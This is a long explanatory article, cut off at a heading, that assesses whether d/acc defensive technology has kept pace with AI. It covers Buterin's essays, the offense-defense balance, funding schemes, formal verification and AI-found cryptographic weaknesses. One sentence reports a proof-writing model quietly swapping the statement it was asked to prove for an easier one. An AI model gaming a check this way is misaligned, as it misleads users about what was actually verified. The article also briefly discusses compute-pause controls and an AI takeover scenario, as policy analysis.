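# Has defensive technology kept pace with AI? Published assessments by d/acc proponents and their critics

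## What d/acc proposes and how its progress can be judged

d/acc is a program for steering technological progress. The name is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in November 2023. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and fact-checking tools, and to build them in forms that do not hand more power to governments or large companies. Most of the urgency comes from artificial intelligence. If AI makes it easier to break into computers, design pathogens or run scams, then defenses have to improve at least as fast. Buterin, the people who fund defensive projects and a number of critics have since published very different judgements of whether they have.

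To compare those judgements, one needs to know what Buterin wrote in 2023 and what would count as progress since.

### The argument of the 2023 essay

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after the investor Marc Andreessen's "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was making a similar case, while people worried about AI were asking developers to pause. Buterin used the image of a road to describe the disagreement. People who distrust technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead, so they want to move faster. Buterin sees danger behind and a fork ahead, with good and bad branches. In a 2024 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he explained that a bear is also chasing the traveler, so standing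 still is dangerous too.

Buterin wrote that the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. He puts defense first, both because it saves lives and because it helps loosely governed societies survive. Switzerland leaves much of its power with its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and Buterin thinks this system could survive partly because mountains make the country hard to invade. He calls the Eurasian steppe, which had no such barrier, the exact opposite of a governance utopia. He argues that technology can play a similar role to the mountains, since faster vaccine production gives people less reason to go after superspreaders and a more secure internet gives governments less reason to invade privacy in pursuit of hackers.

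"Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up, in the belief that the order in which they arrive matters. Buterin took this idea from the effective altruism movement, which calls it differential technology development. Decentralization and democracy concern who controls the technologies. A d/acc tool should work without a trusted central authority, and some of Buterin's favorite tools help large groups make decisions.

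d/acc therefore shares e/acc's enthusiasm but rejects its indifference to direction. Buterin calls it a more selective "subspecies" of e/acc and argues that profit alone will not pick the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering, in his telling, because governments agreed to make it recover. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, whose *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) appeared two days later, liked the vision but noticed that Buterin never says how to change the market. Safety is a public good, and markets undersupply those. The makers of the Covid vaccines, Nielsen points out, captured almost none of the value they created.

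Buterin opposes slowing down technology in general because he thinks even a ten-year delay would do great harm, and because he fears the authority that would have to enforce a halt. He is less firm about advanced AI. He ran nine small polls on social media asking whether people would rather have a single body monopolize highly advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it, and the majority chose to wait every time. Nielsen rightly cautions that people who follow Buterin already tend to distrust central power. *d/acc: one year later* (2025) concedes that Buterin's first essay offered no specific strategy to "slow down the bad". Critics who expect very powerful AI within a few years regard this as the main gap in the program.

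In the 2025 essay, Buterin also gives his clearest explanation of why he wants decentralization, defense and acceleration together. He argues that decentralizing and accelerating without caring about defense leads to a world where attack is easy, with constant risk of catastrophe or of some "protector" seizing permanent control. Building defenses but trusting a central authority to run them overlooks the danger the authority itself can pose; his example is the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. A society that defends itself but gives up on progress loses the benefits of growth and lets whoever cheats get ahead.

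Sorting technologies into offensive and defensive is harder than the slogan suggests. Buterin acknowledges ambiguous examples but treats them as edge cases. Nielsen thinks the problem is more basic, since most technologies have both uses. Countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Nielsen also raises the possibility of "recipes for ruin", which d/acc does not address. These are technologies so destructive and so easy to make that only ignorance of them keeps anyone safe.

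### What existed in 2023, and what Buterin hoped for

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He splits the world of atoms by scale, into large-scale physical defense and biological defense. He splits the world of bits by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They can when someone empties a stranger's digital wallet, so he calls protection against such theft cyber defense. He uses the term information defense for cases where they often can't agree, such as when two camps accuse each other of lying.

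*My techno-optimism* mentions missile shields briefly and focuses on infrastructure that keeps working when supply lines fail. Starlink, the satellite internet service, had already kept Ukraine connected through a year and a half of war. Buterin hoped for tools that would let people live, even comfortably, without long international supply chains, because he expected broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. In the interview he asked for a "Starlink of electricity", with homes and villages running on their own solar power, and for equivalents in food and vaccines. He was wary of weapons because their makers cannot know which war they will be used in next.

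The essay's longest list of defensive projects is in biology. In 2021 Buterin had given away a large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, which turned out to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Part of the proceeds became Balvi, a fund for open-source work against airborne disease. By the time of the essay, Balvi was paying for research on far-UVC (ultraviolet light that disinfects air); air filtering and air-quality monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States; open-source vaccine projects; cheap molecular tests; better masks; and software that looks for outbreaks in public data. Buterin hoped that monitoring would detect a new pandemic automatically and that people around the world would have a locally made vaccine or other preventive, taken as a nose spray or inhaled mist, all within a month. Cleaner indoor air would meanwhile slow the spread. He thought "a medium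 amount of funding" could achieve this.

As evidence of progress in cyber defense, Vitalik Buterin cited security chips in phones, applications moving into browsers that isolate them from the rest of the machine, hardened operating systems such as GrapheneOS, and the first serious attempts to replace passwords. He also noted that hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency had been open to theft by any sufficiently good hacker for over a decade, and most of it was still there. He acknowledged that spam had pushed email into the hands of a few large providers and that websites were blocking people who used privacy tools. He placed his hopes in cryptography, above all zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact while revealing nothing else, for instance that they are a citizen of some country without saying which citizen. One such system, Zupass, had a few thousand users, mostly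 people attending Ethereum events.

The cyber chapter doesn't cover the use of AI to find software flaws, which is now the central topic in the field. In the 2024 interview, Buterin reasoned that if everyone has an excellent bug-finder, developers will run it before they release anything, and the end result is plausibly code without bugs. He also hoped AI would make it practical to prove mathematically that software meets a written specification, which is called formal verification.

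In information defense, he most liked Community Notes, the Twitter (now X) system that attaches corrections to posts and shows those that users from across the political spectrum approve. He also liked prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probability estimates, and the lists of known scam sites in some cryptocurrency wallets. He wanted Community Notes built into browsers so that it covers the whole internet, AI traders in markets that attract few bettors, and scam protection turned on by default. He admitted to some "shoehorning" in this category, since several of these tools do more to help well-meaning people agree than to protect them from attackers.

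The essay is hard to use as a baseline because it gives almost no numbers. Its closest thing to a target is a vaccine within a month of an outbreak, and it sets no date by which the pipeline should exist. With so few targets, anyone looking for progress on its list will nearly always find some.

### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance underlies all four domains. It compares how hard it is to attack with how hard it is to protect in a given domain at a given time. For example, if a $50 bicycle lock can be cut with $10 cutters (the prices are invented), the thief spends one dollar for every five the owner spent, and the balance favors offense. If a new $50 lock can be cut only with a $250 power tool, the balance has moved toward defense at no extra cost to the owner.

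Political scientists developed the idea of an offense-defense balance to study war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, generalize this to any kind of attack. Their measure is D/A, where D is what the defender spends and A is the least an attacker must spend to expect a chosen degree of success against that defense. A higher number means an easier attack. The lock scores 5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

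On this account, a domain has many balances, because each depends on the goal, the kind of conflict and the parties. A thief who wants only the front wheel faces a different problem from one who wants the whole bicycle, and so does a gang that will reuse its power tool two hundred times.

The balance between attack and defense can also change simply because both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall, where half a wall is worth much less than half of a whole one because an attacker can go around it. They argue that software flaws work similarly. When both sides start finding more flaws, the attacker gains at first by finding ones the defender has missed. If the search goes on long enough, according to a summary in War on the Rocks, the defender eventually finds them all and leaves the attacker nothing. AI scales up that search. But the model doesn't show when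 the advantage will shift to defenders, and it assumes that defenders keep looking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations with old systems and small security budgets, challenges that assumption. It argues that a company that invests nothing in defense loses to an attacker who invests a little, whatever the theoretical balance.

Some researchers doubt that it is worth asking whether the offense-defense balance favors attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025) lists rival meanings of the term, from the extent of damage to the ease of coercion, and concludes that the useful question is whether and how AI shifts the balance. Because defenses can improve while attackers keep their advantage, published assessments that seem to disagree may both be right.

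### Four kinds of measure

Claims about progress also differ in what they count. Input measures count money and effort, output measures count things built, adoption measures count the people or systems using those things, and outcome measures count harm prevented. For air filters, these could be research spending, filters made, buildings fitted with them, and infections prevented.

Kevin Owocki of Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source projects, reports in *d/acc Market Map* (2026) that Balvi and Kanro, Buterin's two giving funds, have distributed over $400 million for open-source biosecurity, pandemic prevention and indoor air quality. Owocki lists this funding under "deployed examples", but it is an input. The total doesn't show how much went to filters or whether anyone got a better filter as a result.

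A quieter, cheaper air filter that passes its laboratory tests is an output, but it can still sit unused in a warehouse. HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles, are decades old, yet Buterin complained in the 80,000 Hours interview that "everyone in theoryland agrees" every room should have filtering or ultraviolet light while hardly anyone was trying to make it happen. The problem is adoption. Deployment lag is the time between a defense becoming available and most of those who need it using it, and for filters it has already been very long. Schools have to find the budget, someone has to change the filter, and the benefit goes largely to people other than the buyer.

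Even wide adoption may not prevent much disease. In the same interview, Buterin described a made-up worst-case plague in which each infected person infects 18 others, and guessed that filters or ultraviolet light everywhere might bring that down to nine or less. If filtering halves transmission wherever it runs, using it in rooms that account for a tenth of all transmission lowers 18 to 17.1. Using it in every room lowers 18 to nine, still far above one, the level below which an outbreak shrinks. For a disease that starts at 1.8, the same filters in the same rooms lower the figure to 0.9 and end the epidemic. Inputs, outputs and adoption are identical in these last two cases, but the outcome differs because the threat does. A defender can therefore improve on those three measures every year and still fall behind.

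Outcomes are also the hardest to observe, since an epidemic that never happened leaves no record, and a quiet year may only mean that nobody attacked. Funders can more easily add up grants and count prototypes. In a later post, *The d/acc Ecosystem* (2026), Owocki argues that money should go to whatever reduces harm, which would require evidence of outcomes. Most of the 2023 baseline is evidence of funding and prototypes. The Zupass figures are limited evidence of adoption, and the unstolen cryptocurrency is about as close as the essay comes to evidence of an outcome.

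### Who publishes assessments

The people who publish these judgements know different parts of the subject. Buterin issued progress reports in 2025 and 2026, and he is also one of the largest funders of the work they cover. Other funders and builders, such as Owocki and the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First, which opened a defensive-technology program in 2024, know their own projects closely and have a stake in them. Security practitioners draw on the attacks they deal with. For instance, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, cites an April 2026 letter to the Financial Times from Richard Horne of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about retaining the defender's advantage against frontier AI. AI safety researchers tend to start with how the newest models could be misused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the balance as the relative advantage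 between attackers and defenders, notes that tools for finding software flaws help both, and cites a study suggesting that attackers are currently ahead in biosecurity.

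## Buterin's own progress reports, 2025 and 2026

Buterin published his first review of d/acc on 5 January 2025, just over a year after the essay that launched it. Most of *d/acc: one year later* restates the program, answers critics and discusses funding. It lists progress in a single six-item sentence, followed by a short account of a conference. His 2026 writing on defense is narrower, mostly about computer security and cryptography, but it focuses far more on attackers. Between the two, he barely changed his mind about where things will end up, but he came to see the dangers on the way there as much worse.

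### The list of January 2025

The first item is progress on "verifiable open-source vaccines", whose recipes and production methods anyone can inspect. This is a claim about output, but Buterin names no candidate, trial result or production time. His 2023 hope of a vaccine within a month reappears in a short story set in 2042. In the story, scientists identify a new virus, and by the next day pocket air testers can detect it. Open-source instructions for a vaccine are expected within weeks. Widespread air filtering already keeps transmission low, and it is enough for 60% of people to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. The pandemic is over two months later, though simulations show it might have been five times worse than Covid.

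The story is the closest thing in the essay to a target, and it describes an outcome, as a target should. But the critics Buterin answers later in the essay expect human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that, around 2031. If they are right, the date of his story is eleven years too late.

Buterin reports "growing recognition" of the value of indoor air quality. He had earlier complained that such agreement seldom led to action, so this is weak evidence that practice has changed.

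Two items concern information. Buterin says Community Notes was "continuing to shine" but gives no figure to support this, and he doesn't return to his 2023 hope of building it into browsers. He also says prediction markets had "a breakout year" as an information tool. That is probably true of adoption, but a market can attract many more bettors without many more people using its prices to decide what to believe.

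The strongest adoption claim on the list concerns ZK-SNARKs, a compact form of zero-knowledge proof. Buterin reports that they had reached government ID and social media, and were helping to secure Ethereum wallets through "account abstraction", which lets a program, instead of a single secret key, decide which payments a wallet will approve. His example in 2023 was Zupass, which had a few thousand users, so government use would be a real advance, but he gives no user numbers this time. The essay also cites Cursive, an app that lets two people discover shared interests without revealing the rest of their data. People used it at Edge City, a gathering in Chiang Mai that grew out of an earlier Buterin project, so that example still comes from enthusiasts.

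The last technology on the list is open-source imaging, with uses in medicine and in brain-computer interfaces. Buterin mentions the small, low-cost devices that Openwater is building, which might help treat tiny blood clots or cancers. These devices are outputs, but they are not obviously defenses. Buterin connects them to defense by adding a new axis to his 2023 chart, running from "survive" to "thrive", and arguing that the same science often serves both ends. For example, solar panels drive growth and also keep a village lit when the grid fails, and research on viruses that linger in the body may bear on Long Covid and on aging. He may well be right about these connections, but the new axis widens what can count as progress, and the 2023 list already made it hard to conclude that there had been none.

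In autumn 2024, Devcon, the main gathering of Ethereum developers, hosted a "d/acc Discovery Day" with speakers on biology, physical defense, cybersecurity, information and neurotechnology. Buterin was pleased that people from such different fields were interested in each other's work. The day was an input to defensive technology, since people put time into it and it may lead to projects later.

The list has no entry for physical defense. Buterin had asked for a "Starlink of electricity" the year before, but his closest update is only a general remark that solar power and batteries are good for resilience.

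He also doesn't compare the six items on his list with trends in offense. He doesn't discuss whether scams or break-ins had grown over the same year, or whether making a pathogen had become easier. He mentions threats elsewhere, such as the rapid spread of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza, but only to discuss regulation. Some of his reasons for optimism also apply to attackers, who benefit too when writing software becomes significantly easier than it was two years earlier and when advances such as CRISPR, a gene-editing method, make all kinds of biotechnology more accessible.

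### Proprietary leaders and the funding problem

Buterin himself makes the most damaging point against the d/acc program, writing that the leading projects in most of its areas are proprietary. He names vaccines, brain-computer interfaces, wrist sensors that read muscle signals, eye tracking, anti-aging medicines and hardware.

A company's proprietary vaccine protects people from the virus as well as an open one would, but it doesn't meet d/acc's other requirement, which is to spread power. Someone who only wants defense to keep pace can therefore count proprietary products as progress, while Buterin can count them only in part. He thinks they also do practical harm, because closed products make it harder to win the public's trust, and companies competing to own an industry lose sight of the larger race to have protection ready before superintelligent AI arrives.

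Buterin's remedy is decentralized public funding, because a program that avoids central points of control gives up much of what companies normally charge for. He says several grantees of Balvi, his biosecurity fund, are nonetheless building successful businesses on open source. He has spent years designing funding schemes for projects that can't do this, and he openly acknowledges the schemes' faults.

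Quadratic funding, the best known scheme, tops up small donations from a shared pool. In the textbook version, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. A hundred people giving $1 each produce $10,000, while one person giving $100 produces $100. Because the formula rewards broad support, projects campaign for donors, and Buterin accepts the criticism that the scheme quickly becomes a popularity contest. Background software that everyone depends on gets nothing. The blockchain project Optimism runs another scheme, in which a small panel of experts rewards past work. Popularity influences these votes less, but panel members are more likely to vote for their friends.

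His latest attempt is deep funding. Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a result and by how much, and competing AI models fill in the thousands of comparisons that jurors don't have time to make. The final answer is the blend of models that best matches the jurors' judgments. Buterin prefers comparisons because people are bad at estimating absolute values. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

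This may well improve how a fund divides its money, but it can't show whether defense is keeping up, because ranking projects against each other doesn't measure whether together they are enough.

### Two stopgaps

The criticism of his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community, which argued that the essay had no plan for slowing dangerous technology if superintelligence is only a few years away. In response, he imagined the "least convenient world", where AI risk is high and superintelligence may be five years away, and asked which rules he would support there.

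Buterin starts with reasons to be careful about regulation. California's SB-1047, the main American proposal of 2024, covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model nearly as good as the leading ones for about $6 million. Buterin concludes that most regulation suits the time when it is written but becomes outdated. He also thinks that militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from regulation.

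Liability, the milder of Buterin's two proposals, would let people harmed by AI sue. He prefers to hold users liable, because they decide what the AI does and because a user who has to pay for damage will prefer closely controlled tools to autonomous agents. Since users are often too poor or too anonymous to pay for a disaster, he also accepts liability for the companies that develop and run the models.

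His most original suggestion is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable too. If an AI broke into a hospital's servers and used them in an attack, the hospital would owe damages, so hospitals would have a reason to secure their servers beforehand. Liability would give owners a motive to adopt defenses that already exist, which his list of achievements can't do. It would also fall hardest on organizations with old systems and small budgets, which need protection most and can least afford it.

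If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would favor a hardware "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. Each week the chip would need new signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, and the hardware would stop if any of the three declined to sign.

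The same signatures would cover every machine, so nobody could keep one country's or one army's computers running without keeping all of them running. This is Buterin's answer to the problem of military exemptions. He contrasts this equal treatment with Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the AI race and then force China to accept limits. He adds that having the switch would burden developers little, and that having to go online every week would be annoying enough to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops.

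If, for illustration, the supply of computing power doubled every year, a 90% cut would set it back a little over three years, and a 99% cut between six and seven. Buterin thinks a delay of that length would be enough to decide a fast contest between people and a runaway AI, and that a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

The proposal is odd coming from someone who wants fewer central points of control, because the bodies holding the signatures would have enormous power, even if they could use it only on everyone at once. Buterin calls both ideas temporary stopgaps with holes in them. He writes that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. The pause is meant to give cyber, biological and information defenses time to develop. So by January 2025 he already accepted that building defenses might not be enough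 by itself if timelines were short. He did not say how likely short timelines were, except that superintelligence might take five years or fifty.

### Formal verification, May 2026

In July 2025 Buterin defended his program against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI takeover. His next long assessment of a defensive technology came on 18 May 2026, in an essay on software security that the news site ChainCatcher republished as *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?* (2026). He opens by saying that AI models are getting good at finding flaws in code, and that a flaw in a program that holds cryptocurrency can let North Korean hackers empty it with no way to recover the money.

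Buterin rejects two reactions to AI bug-finding. Some people had concluded that defenders can stay safe only by outspending attackers on AI, and others wanted to give up on open-source software so that attackers couldn't read the code. He thinks either would make people depend on a few powerful organizations. He considers AI bug-finding a severe but transitional problem, and expects defenders to end up better off than they were before it. Inabinet, in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, called this view contrarian, since most discussion had centered on how AI makes flaws easier to discover.

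Buterin's confidence rests largely on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code has a stated property. A simple program checks each step of the proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone who trusts the checker can then ignore the code and read only the statement that the proof establishes.

Formal verification is nearly sixty years old but has remained a specialty because the proofs are tedious to write. AI now writes them, and its unreliability doesn't matter much because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs. Buterin uses Leanstral, a model made for this task, which runs slowly on his laptop, at about 15 tokens (word fragments) a second. This matters for d/acc because individuals can use the defense without a large company's permission. He once caught the model replacing the statement it was meant to prove with an easier one, so the user still has to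 read the statement.

Buterin also devotes much of the essay to failures of formal verification. In 2011 researchers found bugs in a formally verified compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run. It had produced an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a field whose minimum is −32,768. The proof assumed that a later tool would catch such errors. In November 2025 the security engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that a partly verified signature library gave different keys on different machines for the same input, because nobody had finished verifying the part that failed. Buterin attributes most of the failures to people verifying only some of the code or forgetting to state a property that mattered. He adds that no proof can show software to be "secure" in the everyday sense, because that means matching what people want, and nobody can write all of that down.

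The evidence for the optimistic half is less developed. Arklib aims to produce a fully verified STARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof system, and evm-asm aims to produce a fully verified version of the engine that runs Ethereum's programs. Both were still in progress. Buterin also shows a chart of catalogued software flaws and attributes their decades of decline to safer programming languages, better testing and isolation techniques. He quotes developers at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, who believe they can now find nearly all their bugs. The chart is closer to an outcome measure than anything in the 2025 essay, but it counts only flaws that people have found and reported, so it depends partly on how hard they look.

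Buterin also expects AI to produce a lot of hastily written code and the total number of bugs to rise. He hopes defenders can protect a small "secure core", such as an operating system's central part or Ethereum itself, which developers would verify very thoroughly while everything else runs in isolation with as few permissions as possible. Attackers would still get into plenty of programs outside the core but would find little there worth taking. He doesn't say how long the transition will last.

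### Cryptography, October to December 2026

The security of verified code can depend on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve. The May essay mentions this dependency in passing, but it became urgent by the end of the year. One of the essay's examples is a proof about the key exchange in Signal, the encrypted messaging app. The proof shows that anyone who can break the exchange by listening in could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. If someone finds a fast method for that problem, the proof will still be correct but will no longer show that the exchange is safe.

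On 8 October Buterin warned that AI might find such methods. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reported that Buterin was most concerned about lattice-based cryptography, which protects secrets with math problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. This was awkward because engineers had chosen lattices as the replacement that would withstand future quantum computers. Lattices also underlie ML-DSA, a new standard for digital signatures. Buterin advised people to reduce their exposure without rushing to move their money between wallets.

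In EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026), Buterin says that existing algorithms are unlikely to break completely and that the new AI-assisted methods may be too cumbersome to use. To illustrate with invented figures, an attack that needs 2^100 steps instead of 2^128 has about 270 million times fewer steps, but it is still slower if each step takes a billion times as long. Where the security margin has shrunk, developers can use longer keys and accept slower software. He expects a single severe disruption and then a tougher baseline.

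Whether that is right depends on what kind of attack turns up. Buterin is betting on a method that halves the exponent, so that 2^128 steps become 2^64. A key of about twice the strength would then restore the old margin with tolerable overhead. If the attacker's work instead grew only modestly as keys got longer, no practical key length would help and people would have to abandon the system.

On December 2, US agencies announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use, and on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that researchers using their unreleased models had done so. Halvorsen (2026) reported in *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe* that the labs withheld the methods, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the findings do not affect the official US post-quantum standards. Halvorsen also reported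 that the next day the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, told people to treat a widely used elliptic curve called BN254 as insecure. In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a mathematical structure with an operation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. The foundation also advised users of Tornado Cash, an app that hides who paid whom, to withdraw their funds over the coming weeks.

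The same day, Buterin wrote that a second curve, BLS12-381, was "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". Ethereum's validators, the computers that approve new blocks of transactions, sign with it. He acknowledged that his evidence was rumor from unverified "whisper networks". Nine Bitcoin developers had said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reported that the foundation said the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets are safe. That is calmer than Buterin's post, but both could be true if only a government could attack the validators and none has yet.

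The foundation's warning about BN254 affects Buterin's 2025 list because it concerns the cryptography behind privacy apps that run on zero-knowledge proofs, and he had listed the spread of those proofs as progress. This shows that adoption can rise while protection falls, since an adoption figure from 2025 would have counted systems that people now need to leave. The warning does not invalidate zero-knowledge proofs in general, and developers can rebuild the apps on other mathematics.

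The table sets out Buterin's verdicts in order.

| Date | Domain | Claim | Kind of evidence | Offense counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Biology | Progress on open-source vaccines | Output, no figures | No |
| Jan 2025 | Biology | More people value clean indoor air | Opinion, a step before adoption | No |
| Jan 2025 | Information | Community Notes keeps doing well | His own judgement | No |
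| Jan 2025 | Information | Breakout year for prediction markets | Adoption, no figures | No |
| Jan 2025 | Cybersecurity | Zero-knowledge proofs reach government ID, social media and wallets | Adoption, no figures | No |
| Jan 2025 | Medicine | Open-source imaging tools | Output, no figures | No |
| Jan 2025 | All | Devcon day brings the fields together | Input | No |
| May 2026 | Cybersecurity | Defenders will end up better off after a hard transition | Unfinished outputs, a chart of known flaws, a forecast | Yes |
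| Oct 2026 | Cryptography | AI may weaken lattice-based systems; avoid hasty moves | Trends in AI mathematics | Yes |
| Dec 2026 | Cryptography | Validator curve no longer comfortably safe | Unverified reports | Yes |
| Dec 2026 | Cryptography | One disruption, then a tougher baseline | Forecast | Yes |

In the last column, offense goes from absent to central in under two years, yet the May and December forecasts both describe a bad period followed by a more secure world. By December, the problems expected in the bad period had spread from mistakes in code, which programmers can fix one at a time, to the underlying mathematics, where a whole network has to change together. In an essay late in the year, Buterin also addressed who should control AI, arguing against relying on one safety-minded company to take a decisive lead, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards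 Beyond One Company* (2026).

He says Ethereum's developers have reworked its roadmap toward hash-based cryptography. A hash function turns any input into a short, scrambled fingerprint, and hash-based systems are safe as long as nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint or find two inputs that share one. They need less intricate mathematics than curves or lattices do, which leaves an AI less structure to exploit. His forecast of one disruption depends on the replacement for curves remaining secure. If the world moves to lattices and AI then weakens them, as he feared in October, everyone has to migrate twice. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026), Ethereum had not yet chosen a replacement for the validators' signatures or a deadline for the switch.

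## What funders and builders report about their defensive projects

Buterin's reviews give one person's view of a whole field. Funders and builders of defensive projects are better placed to say what the money bought, since they approve the budgets and hear from the project teams afterwards. But they have mostly published sums of money, and hardly any of them report how many people their projects protect, or from what.

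### Gitcoin's map of the field

The broadest survey is the d/acc Market Map of February 2026, in which Owocki tries to show where defensive technology already exists in working systems. He sorts projects along two of Buterin's axes, atoms against bits and "survive" against "thrive". He lists fourteen deployed examples, or thirteen without the repeated entry for zero-knowledge proofs. Only three are physical: Buterin's two giving funds, community solar and battery networks, and RISC-V, a free design for the basic instructions a chip carries out, which lets manufacturers avoid depending on ARM or Intel. The rest are digital, including the encrypted messenger Signal, the prediction market Polymarket and MACI, a voting system that discourages bribery because voters cannot prove to a buyer how they voted.

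Owocki decides what counts as defensive mostly by the offense-defense balance, comparing the difficulty of attack and defense. Encryption qualifies because scrambling a message takes little computation and unscrambling it without the key takes an impractical amount. This reasoning works well for Signal but less well for some other tools on his list. Superfluid, Sablier and Drips let people receive a payment as a continuous stream instead of a lump sum, which helps developers living on grants, but it is hard to name an attack that streaming makes more difficult. Owocki ends with three questions for judging a technology: whether it spreads power, whether it reduces reliance on chokepoints, and whether it stays stable when attacked. Two of the three are about control, so a tool can qualify by being decentralized without protecting anybody from an identifiable attacker.

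He is even vaguer about "deployed". He sets no minimum number of users, and only three entries include figures, all for money given out: the $400 million from Buterin's funds, over $60 million that Gitcoin has distributed through quadratic funding, and over 60 million OP, the Optimism project's token, across seven rounds of rewards for past work. Readers therefore cannot tell whether millions of people rely on a tool or only a few hundred have tried it.

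The map also doesn't record threats. Owocki describes the field as a stack with cryptography at the bottom, and he writes that nothing above it is trustworthy without it. Ten months later the Ethereum Foundation was telling people to treat one widely used curve as insecure, but under the map's rules that warning would not have changed any entry. Owocki also names no AI tool that finds or repairs software flaws, although most of the recent activity in cyber defense has been in that area. He leaves out the proprietary vaccines and hardware that Buterin had called the leaders in their areas.

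Two of the fourteen entries are Gitcoin's own products, an identity checker called Passport and its grants program. Owocki concludes that funding mechanisms are a strategic lever for the whole field. That may be true, but Gitcoin sells funding mechanisms, so his less flattering conclusion deserves more weight. He judges digital defenses comparatively mature and says that decentralized energy, backup manufacturing and biosecurity have not kept pace with them. This compares one kind of defense with another, though, and doesn't show whether any of them has kept pace with attackers.

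Gitcoin is blunter in other writing. In one undated article, it concedes that the field still lacks mature ways to map, evaluate or fund defensive technology, and that some work branded as "safety" does not reduce harm on balance. In another, it argues that offense extends its lead with every month that lacks systematic funding. Gitcoin has a fundraiser's interest in making that claim, but it is notable that a d/acc supporter assumes offense is ahead.

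### Buterin's funds, start-ups and crypto grants

The largest number on the map is also the least certain. Owocki first credits Balvi and Kanro together with distributing over $400 million, and later in the same article he credits Balvi alone. A history from the crypto news site CoinGape might explain the figure. It reports that the Covid relief effort in India that received Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens sold over $400 million worth of them and sent $100 million back to Buterin at the start of 2022, which he used to set up Balvi. The $400 million may therefore be the proceeds of the original sale, much of which never went through Balvi, or Balvi and Kanro may have received much more money since. This leaves the best-known funding figure in d/acc uncertain by up to a factor of four.

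Balvi does not seem to have published a review of its results or a count of its successes and failures. Owocki names two grantees: Openwater, whose imaging devices were on Buterin's January 2025 list, and Varro, which makes sensors for airborne pathogens. He doesn't say how many sensors are in use or whether one has ever detected an outbreak. The money may still have been well spent, because Balvi backs early research, where a good fund should expect many failures. Scientists may well publish the results of individual projects in their own papers, but nobody can tell from the total how the portfolio is doing.

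In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) announced that he would run a start-up program at Entrepreneur First for a small group of founders, starting in London that September. He defines def/acc as building better defensive technology. Unlike Buterin's program, Clifford's doesn't require a company to spread power. Microsoft supplied cloud computing credits, which the founders could use to train models. The program does not seem to have published what became of those companies. Owocki cites its launch as a sign that institutions are taking defense seriously.

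Start-ups have to find buyers for their products, an outside test that grant recipients can avoid. If a few hundred hospitals pay for a security tool year after year, that is decent evidence of adoption that doesn't depend on the investor's opinion. The test is biased against defenses such as air filters, which mostly benefit people other than the buyer.

*Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, reports that over $150 million has been distributed through Gitcoin's quadratic funding, Optimism's rewards for past work, and Octant, which gives away income from staking (deposits that help secure the Ethereum network). The money mainly supports Ethereum's own software needs, so only part of it funds defense in the ordinary sense. After six years, they write, three problems remain open: when to release money, whose preferences should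 steer it, and how to measure outcomes and use them in the next decision. The measurement problem is serious for Optimism because it pays for demonstrated impact.

### The larger philanthropies

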